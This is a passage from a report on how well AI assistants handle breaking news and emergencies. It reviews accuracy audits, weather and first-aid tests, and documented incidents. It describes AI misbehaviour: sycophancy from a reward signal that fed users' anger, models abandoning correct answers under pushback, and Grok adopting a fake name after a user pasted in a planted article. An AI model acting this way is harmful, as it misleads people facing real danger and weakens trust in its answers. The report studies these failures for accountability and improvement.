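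These experiments also don't capture what ranking does to the people who write posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from a ranking system what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Both groups in an experiment draw on the same pool of posts, so comparing them can't reveal the change. Clementson doesn't measure this effect, but Facebook's records of a Polish party that posted more negative material to suit the ranking are consistent with it. When an attack happens, the first posts about it come from people who have already spent years learning what gets attention.

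Exposure is the outcome a platform can change and measure during an emergency. Residents have to see an evacuation notice to act on it, though some who see it may ignore it. A useful trial would measure how many residents of the affected district saw the official notice within the first hour, and how many saw the rumour first. Platforms could run such trials in advance on routine storm warnings and road closures, comparing two prominent positions for the notice so that nobody went without it.

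## Tests of AI assistants on unfolding news

AI assistants answer in private conversations, so outsiders can't count their false answers the way they can count false posts on a public platform. Researchers instead write their own questions, put them to several assistants while the news is fresh, and grade the replies.

### Two weeks of BBC news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They collected articles every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 from six BBC services, in English (for the United States and Canada), Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. Each question asked about a specific detail, such as which city would host a round of peace talks. Six assistants with web search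 answered the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

Four of the six models scored above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, scored 69.0%. These were good results, since the best systems in 2022 scored about 60% on a similar test based on weekly news quizzes. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little because it wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. Newer versions have since replaced all six models.

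The questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test came with five answer options, which real users don't have. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22.

Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages about the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources said 10–12%, and the models answered from the English sources. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source for Hindi questions. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which the models found harder in every language. The researchers also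 sent all questions from American servers, which may have favoured English pages.

Search problems caused most of the errors in other languages too. Of 1,497 errors, 39% occurred because the search found nothing useful and 33% because it found a related page with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. These proportions are approximate, because three AI models sorted the errors and all three agreed on only 55% of them. But in a separate check that supports the conclusion, switching off web search lowered accuracy on the English questions from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would score 20%.

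Users could learn little about an answer's accuracy from whether it included a link. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth.

### Questions that contain a mistake

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. Suzgun and colleagues made 100 of them by changing one detail in questions about American and Canadian news, and added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

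One question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California asked who the six survivors were. One option was "six friends and three mountain guides", including a pair of sisters. The article used that description for the nine people who had died, so choosing it as the answer would have misled a worried relative into thinking the dead were alive.

The four models in this test had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same service. Their scores on the altered questions were much lower:

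| Model | Correct answers | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 17% expected from guessing. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time and searched for details that fitted it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually noticed the mistake but often picked a wrong option anyway. In a real conversation, that might do less harm than the score suggests, provided the reply includes the warning. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without pointing out that the question was wrong, so a user could go on believing the rumour behind it.

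The questions were all in English and were designed to mislead, with tempting wrong answers. The 19% therefore indicates how badly a model can fail, and ordinary users' mistakes would probably cause fewer errors.

### Why an emergency would probably be harder

Suzgun and colleagues tested AI assistants on ordinary news, so their results apply to emergencies only by inference. There are good reasons to expect each weakness to matter more in an emergency.

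People who believe a rumour may ask questions based on false premises without meaning to trick the assistant. After the Southport attack, someone who had seen the false name on X might have asked an assistant when "Ali Al-Shakati" arrived in Britain. Like the question about the avalanche survivors, this one assumes something false, and many people would have been asking it on the same evening.

Good sources are also scarce at first. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The BBC is a favourable case because it is prominent in search results and other outlets usually report the same facts. Those outlets mattered in the test because the BBC restricts AI companies'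 use of its website, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. If a flood cuts off one valley and the only newspaper covering it has similar restrictions, an assistant may find no other source.

The first reports of a local disaster are usually in the local language. A district office or radio station announces that a bridge has closed, and an English summary follows hours later, if at all. The Hindi errors often concerned village-level incidents and statements by local officials, the kind of detail people need in a flood. Hindi also has far more speakers and web pages than most languages, so assistants may well do worse in the languages of northern Ethiopia.

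A major disaster attracts more coverage than an ordinary village story. By the second day, an assistant might have dozens of good reports to draw on, so the disadvantage is probably greatest in the first hours.

### Why other audits report more errors

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The companies have replaced the models behind all four assistants since the study, but the EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

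The 45% includes faults that a multiple-choice test can't detect, such as a missing or misleading source, which affected 31% of answers. EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Suzgun and colleagues found a higher error rate, 29%, without answer options, but they required one exact detail, while the journalists judged whole answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, yet Gemini models came first and third in the BBC test a few months later. The newer versions may have improved, but much of the contrast probably comes from the scoring. The EBU report also noted that the BBC's own share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

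NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests AI assistants only on false claims. It picks ten that are spreading online and asks about each in the three ways Euronews (2025) described: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around safeguards. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 assistants repeated the claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. They included ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with ten new claims, but its summary gives no overall rate.

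The failure rate swings a lot because it is based on only ten claims, so one claim that every assistant gets wrong adds ten points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 40% in June 2025 and 25% a month later. Such swings make it hard to interpret the rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025 reported in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The assistants may have got worse, or NewsGuard may have found harder claims.

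In July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard ran a test that used no malicious requests. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. To pass, an answer had to challenge the false story at the start, analyse it accurately in the body and reach the right conclusion. About three quarters of the answers passed. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France because it repeated the claim first and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. This strict standard suits an emergency, when people may read only the first line.

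| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, with options | Choosing a wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, without options | Not giving the right detail | About 29% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Anything short of a clear rebuttal | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
| EBU, 2025 | Any significant problem, including sourcing | 45% |

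NewsGuard's rate is well below most of the error rates on Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions, which ranged from 30% to 81%. One likely reason is that the claims NewsGuard tested had circulated for some time, so an assistant could often find a fact-check, whereas nobody had rebutted the details that researchers had just invented for the altered questions. A rumour in its first hour is more like those invented details, and it becomes more like the claims NewsGuard tested over the next few days.

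Some assistants still get a false story wrong after a fact-check is published. Full Fact asked several assistants about false stories before and after it published its articles on them. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to answer correctly about some fake pictures of Earth, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly. Grok also corrected an invented quotation attributed to the mayor of New York, but then introduced a new error.

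NPR also tested ordinary search engines, counting a failure when all the relevant links on the first page of results repeated the false story. The search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than the assistants did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair for an ordinary day, but questions about a rumour may be among the most common during an emergency.

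### An attack with no shortage of facts

*Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) tests whether assistants do better when the facts have been public for years. It covers the 2011 attack in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp. In the audit, nine models answered 104 prompts in English and 104 in Norwegian, ranging from plain factual questions to role-play and hidden false premises.

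The models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 doing best and GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 doing worst. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Llama 3.3 was already old. The models were good at refusing blunt requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, but worse at spotting a conspiracy theory in an ordinary question. Several accepted a false statement that the attacker had never belonged to a political party, and only Claude Fable 5 corrected it cleanly.

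Vatndal and colleagues also found a pattern they call "reject-then-launder", in which a model rejects a conspiracy theory but later in the same answer describes the grievances behind it as legitimate. This would be a serious fault after an attack like the one in Belfast, where the danger came from hostility towards migrants as well as from false claims. Such an answer would pass a test that checks only facts.

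The scores are less certain than the pattern. An AI model from xAI and one from OpenAI graded the 5,616 answers, and their results differed by as much as 17 points. Both companies also had models in the test. Employees of Factiverse, which sells software for checking claims, wrote the audit, so they have a commercial interest in finding problems.

In a notice for a webinar that Factiverse sponsored, EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organization that studies disinformation, attributed these failures to how models reason about ideology, "not a shortage of information". The audit shows that models can fail even when good information is easy to find, but it can't show that a shortage is harmless, because this attack is well documented.

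### Weather warnings and first aid

Some emergency questions have an official answer from the start. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested whether an assistant would tell people that conditions were calm during an official weather warning. Fadurudeen recorded alerts from the US National Weather Service in October 2026 and replayed 69 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic had already superseded.

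The model gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases (38%) without the alerts and in none with them. The falsely reassuring answers described the weather as unremarkable or stated that there was no immediate threat, but no answer stated that there was no warning.

Instructing the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts didn't reduce false reassurance. The model made the admission in 12 cases but still gave false reassurance in 31, up from 26, though the difference could be due to chance.

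The model also needed instructions for days without alerts, since users may learn to ignore an app that exaggerates minor weather. When Fadurudeen supplied the alert data with only a basic prompt, the model reported some level of danger for 28 of 32 places that had no alert, though nearly always a minor one. Adding one sentence telling it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced this to 10. The full prompt from the app Fadurudeen built reduced it to zero.

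This was a small study. Fadurudeen graded the answers alone and changed the grading scheme after seeing some of them, which lowered the app's rate of false reassurance from 9% to zero. The recording computer was asleep 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the sample contained almost no tornado, hurricane or wildfire alerts. The model had no web search, unlike most consumer assistants. Fadurudeen didn't score the advice itself, so the results don't show whether the model would tell people to evacuate in time.

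*AI4Fire* (2026), which tested 35 models on wildfire tasks, also supports the conclusion that access to data matters. Six leading models answered at most 16% of database questions correctly on their own and at least 88.5% when they could query the database.

But a model may not give enough weight to the evidence in front of it. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on satellite pictures, including the fairly recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the request named a place known for a disaster, the share of intact scenes that models reported as damaged rose from 7.4% to 12.6%. When it named a place with no well-known disaster, their detection of real damage fell from 68.5% to 54.5%. This concerns rescue planners more than the public, but a resident might upload a photograph, name the town and ask whether it is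 safe to go home.

First aid is easier in one respect, because the advice doesn't change during an emergency. West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five cases, including a drowning and a lightning strike. Both models identified every problem and its urgency correctly. For first-aid advice, Claude scored 2 out of 2 and GPT-4o scored 1.5. Newer models have since superseded both.

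An older Bing chatbot did worse on heart attacks, giving some incorrect advice in 5 of 20 answers for the United States and 9 of 20 for India, according to the review *Large Language Models in Cardiology*. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the countries. In another test, a bystander was unsure whether a victim was breathing, and the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten attempts. A test with single questions would miss this failure to manage a conversation.

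### Real conversations

Most of these tests use carefully written questions, and Suzgun and colleagues stated the date in each one. A frightened person might type three words and misspell the street. When Fadurudeen tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the app's instructions and asked only how to prepare in a given place, the model responded in all 69 cases with a question about what the user was preparing for. That response is reasonable when there is no emergency, but it wastes time during a flood warning.

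Research backed by UNESCO and University College London found that all 15 models tested eventually abandoned accurate answers about climate change when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). A person who has just read a rumour from a trusted friend is likely to push back in the same way. But Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking an assistant to look again at the evidence usually produces a better answer. The outcome may depend on whether the user asks for another check or insists on a particular conclusion, and few people would think about that distinction during an attack.

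The news tests don't cover the first hour of an event because graders need to know the right answer. Suzgun and colleagues had to wait for a BBC article, and some of the false stories NPR used were seven months old. Early in an attack, the best answer to "Who did it?" is often that nobody knows yet. NewsGuard counts a refusal to answer as a failure, which makes sense for a claim known to be false but would penalize caution about a suspect who hasn't been named. Researchers could test the first hour by saving assistants' answers at the time and grading them once the facts are known, much as Fadurudeen saved the weather alerts.

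None of these tests followed users to see what they did with an answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, so most probably wouldn't discover that a cited page is out of date. Some would check another way, by calling a neighbour or looking out of the window. Counting wrong answers can't show how many people would stay at home because an assistant had described the weather as calm, but researchers could study that with a realistic flood exercise.

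## Reported failures of AI assistants in emergencies

Incident reports describe what happened to real users, so they can reveal failures that researchers' prepared questions would miss. Most of the documented cases have one of four causes: an engagement signal used in training distorted the model, the assistant found bad sources or handled good ones badly, it relied on training data that ended before the event, or the company had no adequate procedure for the situation.

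| Incident | What went wrong | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT flattered users and fed their anger | Engagement signal |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | Assistants denied the shooting and named the wrong suspect | Poor retrieval, perhaps some stale knowledge |
| Bondi Beach shooting, December 2025 | Grok misnamed a rescuer and called real pictures fake | Poor retrieval |
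| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | ChatGPT and Perplexity denied it | Stale knowledge, because no search ran |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | OpenAI had banned the attacker's account but not told the police | Inadequate procedure |
| War in Iran, from February 2026 | Grok mislabelled footage of real strikes | Poor retrieval |
| Suicidal users in long conversations | Families say ChatGPT contributed to deaths | Disputed |

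The causes given here are mostly inferences, because companies rarely explain such errors. When Information Age, an Australian technology news site, asked Grok's maker, xAI, about Bondi Beach, xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies". Still, the errors about breaking news look mainly like failures to search or to check. The clearest engagement failure, OpenAI's withdrawn update, did not involve news.

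### Why so many cases involve Grok

X users can tag Grok under a post, and it replies in public, where reporters can find and copy the answer. A wrong answer in a private ChatGPT conversation becomes known only if the user publishes it. Perplexity, which also appears in reports on the Kirk killing, likewise answered questions from a public X account.

Grok also gets a great many questions, so a few dozen documented errors can't show that it is less accurate than its rivals. X users mentioned it 1.8 million times on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. In the BBC news test, Grok 4 came second of six models.

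Other assistants make similar mistakes. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a false claim spread that flight data showed China sending Iran military aid by cargo plane. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 assistants about it, and six repeated it as fact.

A public reply can do harm that a private one can't, because other people treat it as evidence. In August 2025, Grok wrongly said a news agency's photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza was taken in Yemen in 2018. RTÉ reports that people then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph.

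### Bondi Beach

On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old shop owner, wrestled a gun from one of them and survived with gunshot wounds. By early Monday, Grok was misidentifying the rescuer to users as "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious IT professional.

The name apparently came from The Daily, a website made to look like an Australian news outlet. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* describes how Marie-Laure Mathot, of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, investigated the site. A domain lookup showed that someone had registered it on the day of the attack and hidden their identity behind a privacy service in Reykjavik. The photograph of the supposed crime reporter changed whenever the page reloaded. The article also put Crabtree's walk on Saturday, the day before the attack.

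Information Age reconstructed how the story reached Grok. One user asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly named Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article. Grok's answer changed to Crabtree, with added claims that the prime minister had visited him and that he was in line for a bravery award. Other users tried the same trick with mixed success. Grok also mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book.

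Checking a website's age works only on pages that an assistant finds itself. Such a check would have exposed The Daily at once, but in this case a user supplied the text. Facebook used site age in a similar way before the 2020 election, when it slowed the spread of links to new sites.

Grok's answers improved gradually after users repeatedly corrected it. It later named Ahmed and traced the false name to The Daily, though it still occasionally credited Crabtree. A platform can remove a false post by deleting it once, but an assistant writes each reply afresh, so a correction in one conversation doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

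Grok also misidentified images and video. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described the verified video of Ahmed's struggle with the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and a photograph of Ahmed as a picture of an Israeli hostage. It attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone, and corrected itself only after a user asked it to look again.

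One of these errors hurt a victim directly. Conspiracy theorists were claiming that a survivor with blood on his face was an actor, and users shared a Grok reply that called his photograph "staged" or "fake". Other people circulated a picture of someone painting the blood on, made with a Google image generator. Grok's mistake and the generated picture supported the same lie, but the picture required a person who wanted to deceive.

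### The killing of Charlie Kirk

Assistants had made similar errors three months earlier, after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. Futurism quoted a Grok reply that called the shooting a "meme video with edited effects" and said Kirk was fine. Grok later said he had died, then reversed itself again by the next morning. A day after the killing, Perplexity's X account said Kirk had never been shot and was "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025).

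Outdated training data may explain part of this, since Kirk was alive in every document the models had learned from. But a model relying only on that data would have kept denying the event. Grok's answers changed, which suggests that it was searching and either finding different results each time or weighing them differently.

CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before the real suspect's identity became public. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but by then posts with the innocent person's name and face were circulating on X. This resembles Southport, where a false name spread before officials could release the real one.

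Grok also produced altered "enhancements" of photographs that the FBI had released. An enhanced picture can look more informative than the original even though software invented the added detail, which is dangerous when the public is trying to recognize someone.

Propagandists also used AI answers as evidence. According to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies and cited a Google AI summary that included the claim. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find his name.

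### The war in Iran

The attack on Iran in February 2026 began a war that lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Many of the questions that X users put to Grok were about whether a video was real. RTÉ describes several wrong answers:

- Grok identified a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and later as a 2024 fire in Tel Aviv.
- It attributed a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran to a 2017 wildfire in California.
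- It described footage from a girls' school in Minab, where a strike had killed at least 160 people, as the aftermath of an attack in Kabul in 2021.

The last two were more harmful than the first because they presented real suffering as fake. At the time, some X users were claiming the Minab strike had never happened.

ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) found that Grok's answer could also depend on the wording or language of the question. This fits the BBC test, in which assistants often used English pages to answer questions in Hindi. Two neighbours who check the same video in different languages might get opposite answers.

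Grok was sometimes right, though. In *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), ASL19 counted how often Grok cited Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service. The number rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire it had reached 560, in 17 languages. ASL19 didn't grade the answers containing these citations, but the citations show that Grok could find professional fact-checks within hours when somebody had published them.

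Some fact-checkers unintentionally make it harder for AI assistants to use their work. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the software that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

### Whether engagement played a part

Training Grok to please people can't explain its errors about both Bondi and the Tehran video, because that training should have made it give way whenever users disagreed with it. It gave way to a fake article at Bondi, but it didn't give way over the Tehran video, although users attached a Community Note and posted the 2017 wildfire footage for comparison. When Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told Grok to revise its answer about the video, it repeated the same one.

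Distrust of the press is another possible explanation. xAI had instructed Grok in July 2025 that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that such instructions steer it towards scepticism of mainstream sources. But in two cases Grok did use mainstream reporting, though badly. It cited CNN when it mistook Ahmed for a hostage, and the BBC, Al Jazeera and the Associated Press when it misplaced the Tehran video.

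Engagement may still have contributed indirectly, through the material Grok searched. When asked how it handles subjects such as Iran, Grok replied that it prioritizes X posts from verified accounts or with high engagement. A model's description of its own workings is weak evidence because it may just be plausible text, and X did not answer RTÉ's questions. If the description is accurate, Grok's search favors high-engagement posts, as engagement-optimized feeds do. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat concluded that other misinformation on X seemed to have shaped Grok's answers about the Minab school.

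X also pays creators for attention, which encourages people to post fake war footage. Bier said the company had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-made war videos. X responded with an emergency rule that suspended creators from payment for 90 days if they posted AI-made conflict videos without disclosing that they were made with AI.

### Denying that a real event had happened

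On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

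*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour, since ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagreed. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old data can't have been the whole problem.

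Searching costs money and slows a reply, so assistants use an automatic router to select the questions that need it. ChatGPT's router apparently classified *Wired*'s question as not needing a search. Perplexity, by contrast, said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computing power to it. CJR argued that a company has sold a defective product if it advertises live search and then fails to use it on a plain question about the news.

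CJR is probably right about the cause, though a single repeat is weak evidence. By 5 January the capture had dominated the news for two days, which might have made the subject easier for a router to recognize. Searching matters most in the first hours of an emergency. A question about a flood or an attack seems implausible given training data that ended before it happened, and a router that treats the model's old knowledge as sufficient will skip the search when the user needs it.

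In the tests with altered questions, assistants too often accepted a false premise, whereas here they rejected a true one. Training a model to be more sceptical of surprising claims would make the first error less common but the second more common. Searching before contradicting a user helps prevent both.

### Rescues in the mountains

In most of these cases, people received false information, but nobody has shown what they did with it. But a few hikers acted on an assistant's advice and then needed rescuing. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes three 20-year-olds who relied partly on Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. They brought too little food, reached the summit at 7:30 p.m. and got lost on the way down in the dark. In British Columbia, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge after he used Claude to help plan his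 route.

It is unclear how much the assistants were to blame. The teenager had also consulted Google Maps and a hiking app, and the climbers kept going when they should have turned back. Rescue numbers don't show an increase. Nick Meyers, who manages the climbing centre at Mount Shasta, expected an average year. Wyoming had received 312 calls when Peterson wrote in late October, a pace of about 385 for the year, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. But the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who said they used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, so any effect may take time to appear.

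### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the one case where the company partly blamed a signal taken from users' reactions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was too agreeable, and that night they edited its standing instructions. They started restoring the older version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

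OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up ratings were only part of the cause. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that in combination they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift.

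OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. The new reward signal had trained the model to produce largely the same kinds of reaction, so the model would do well on the test even though approval no longer reflected the quality of its answers. Running the test more carefully would not have fixed this. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The expert testers didn't flag it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

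OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user data looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage empty flattery, which pleases users only briefly. It would help less when users never discover that an answer was wrong, as when an assistant wrongly reassures someone about a storm that then misses their town.

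The update is not known to have made any public emergency worse. It is relevant because OpenAI said that the model had, among other things, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An assistant should least encourage those reactions after an attack. The first fix came about three days after the release began, whereas the riot in Southport began the day after the attack.

### Users in crisis

A suicidal person's emergency may take place entirely within a conversation. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the parents of a 16-year-old American who died by suicide blamed ChatGPT, calling it a "suicide coach", and that Congress held hearings in 2025 on what chatbots tell people about suicide and self-harm. In Canada, Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (CP24, 2026). These are the families' allegations, and no court has established what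 part ChatGPT played.

Long conversations are difficult to monitor because warning signs may only be clear when messages are read together. A remark about not sleeping and another, a week later, about giving away a guitar might each look harmless. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges this problem and describes the company's changes. ChatGPT now looks for warning signs across long conversations, suggests local crisis services, and in the most serious cases tells people to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert about signs of acute distress after a human reviews the case. In April 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to let adults choose a trusted contact whom it could notify.

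With that announcement, OpenAI published no figures for how many crises these systems catch or how often they raise false alarms. A person who expects the assistant to alert someone may stop confiding in it, and might then turn to a friend or have nobody to talk to.

It is unresolved whether these cases count as engagement failures. A model that users reward for agreeing with them might well endorse a despairing person's view of their own life, and OpenAI listed reinforcing negative emotions among the faults of its GPT-4o update. But nobody has publicly traced a particular death to a reward signal. The answer affects the remedy. Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, would require crisis protocols, which address the missing procedure. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told CP24 that the government would also have to deal with sycophancy.

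### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 OpenAI's software detected the attacker's account, and human reviewers found that it broke the company's rules. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. Staff had debated calling the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police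 had released her name.

The failure was in OpenAI's threshold for referring accounts, not in optimization for engagement. The detection worked and a person read the messages, but the threshold was too high, requiring an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary explained that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

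OpenAI had begun refining those criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, and so before the attack, which came 16 days before the letter. O'Leary didn't say when the new criteria took effect or whether OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already banned. Rechecking old cases whenever a threshold changes would be an obvious precaution, and would take much less work than monitoring more people.

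According to CP24 (2026), British Columbia Premier David Eby said AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower thresholds, arguing that they would encourage companies to watch private conversations more closely and would expose harmless people to police investigations.

To gauge that risk, suppose software flags a million users a year for violent messages, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. If reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly refer 1% of the rest to the police, that is about 10,000 harmless people, more than 1,000 for each attacker caught. This is a strong argument against referring everyone the software flags, but a weaker one against referring the far fewer accounts that, like this one, worry trained staff enough to debate calling the police.

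Geist proposes that companies disclose their thresholds and publish how often they refer users. The case supports this. In April 2026 OpenAI still described its test as "imminent and credible" risk, nearly the same words as before, but it now applied the test differently enough to reverse its decision about this account. Outsiders could not have learned of that change from the wording. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would similarly require companies to report their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

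Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Families have sued the company in California, and by July the province was preparing its own lawsuit (AFP, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). Nobody can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police would have found and done. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got the weapons, and what mental health care was available (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

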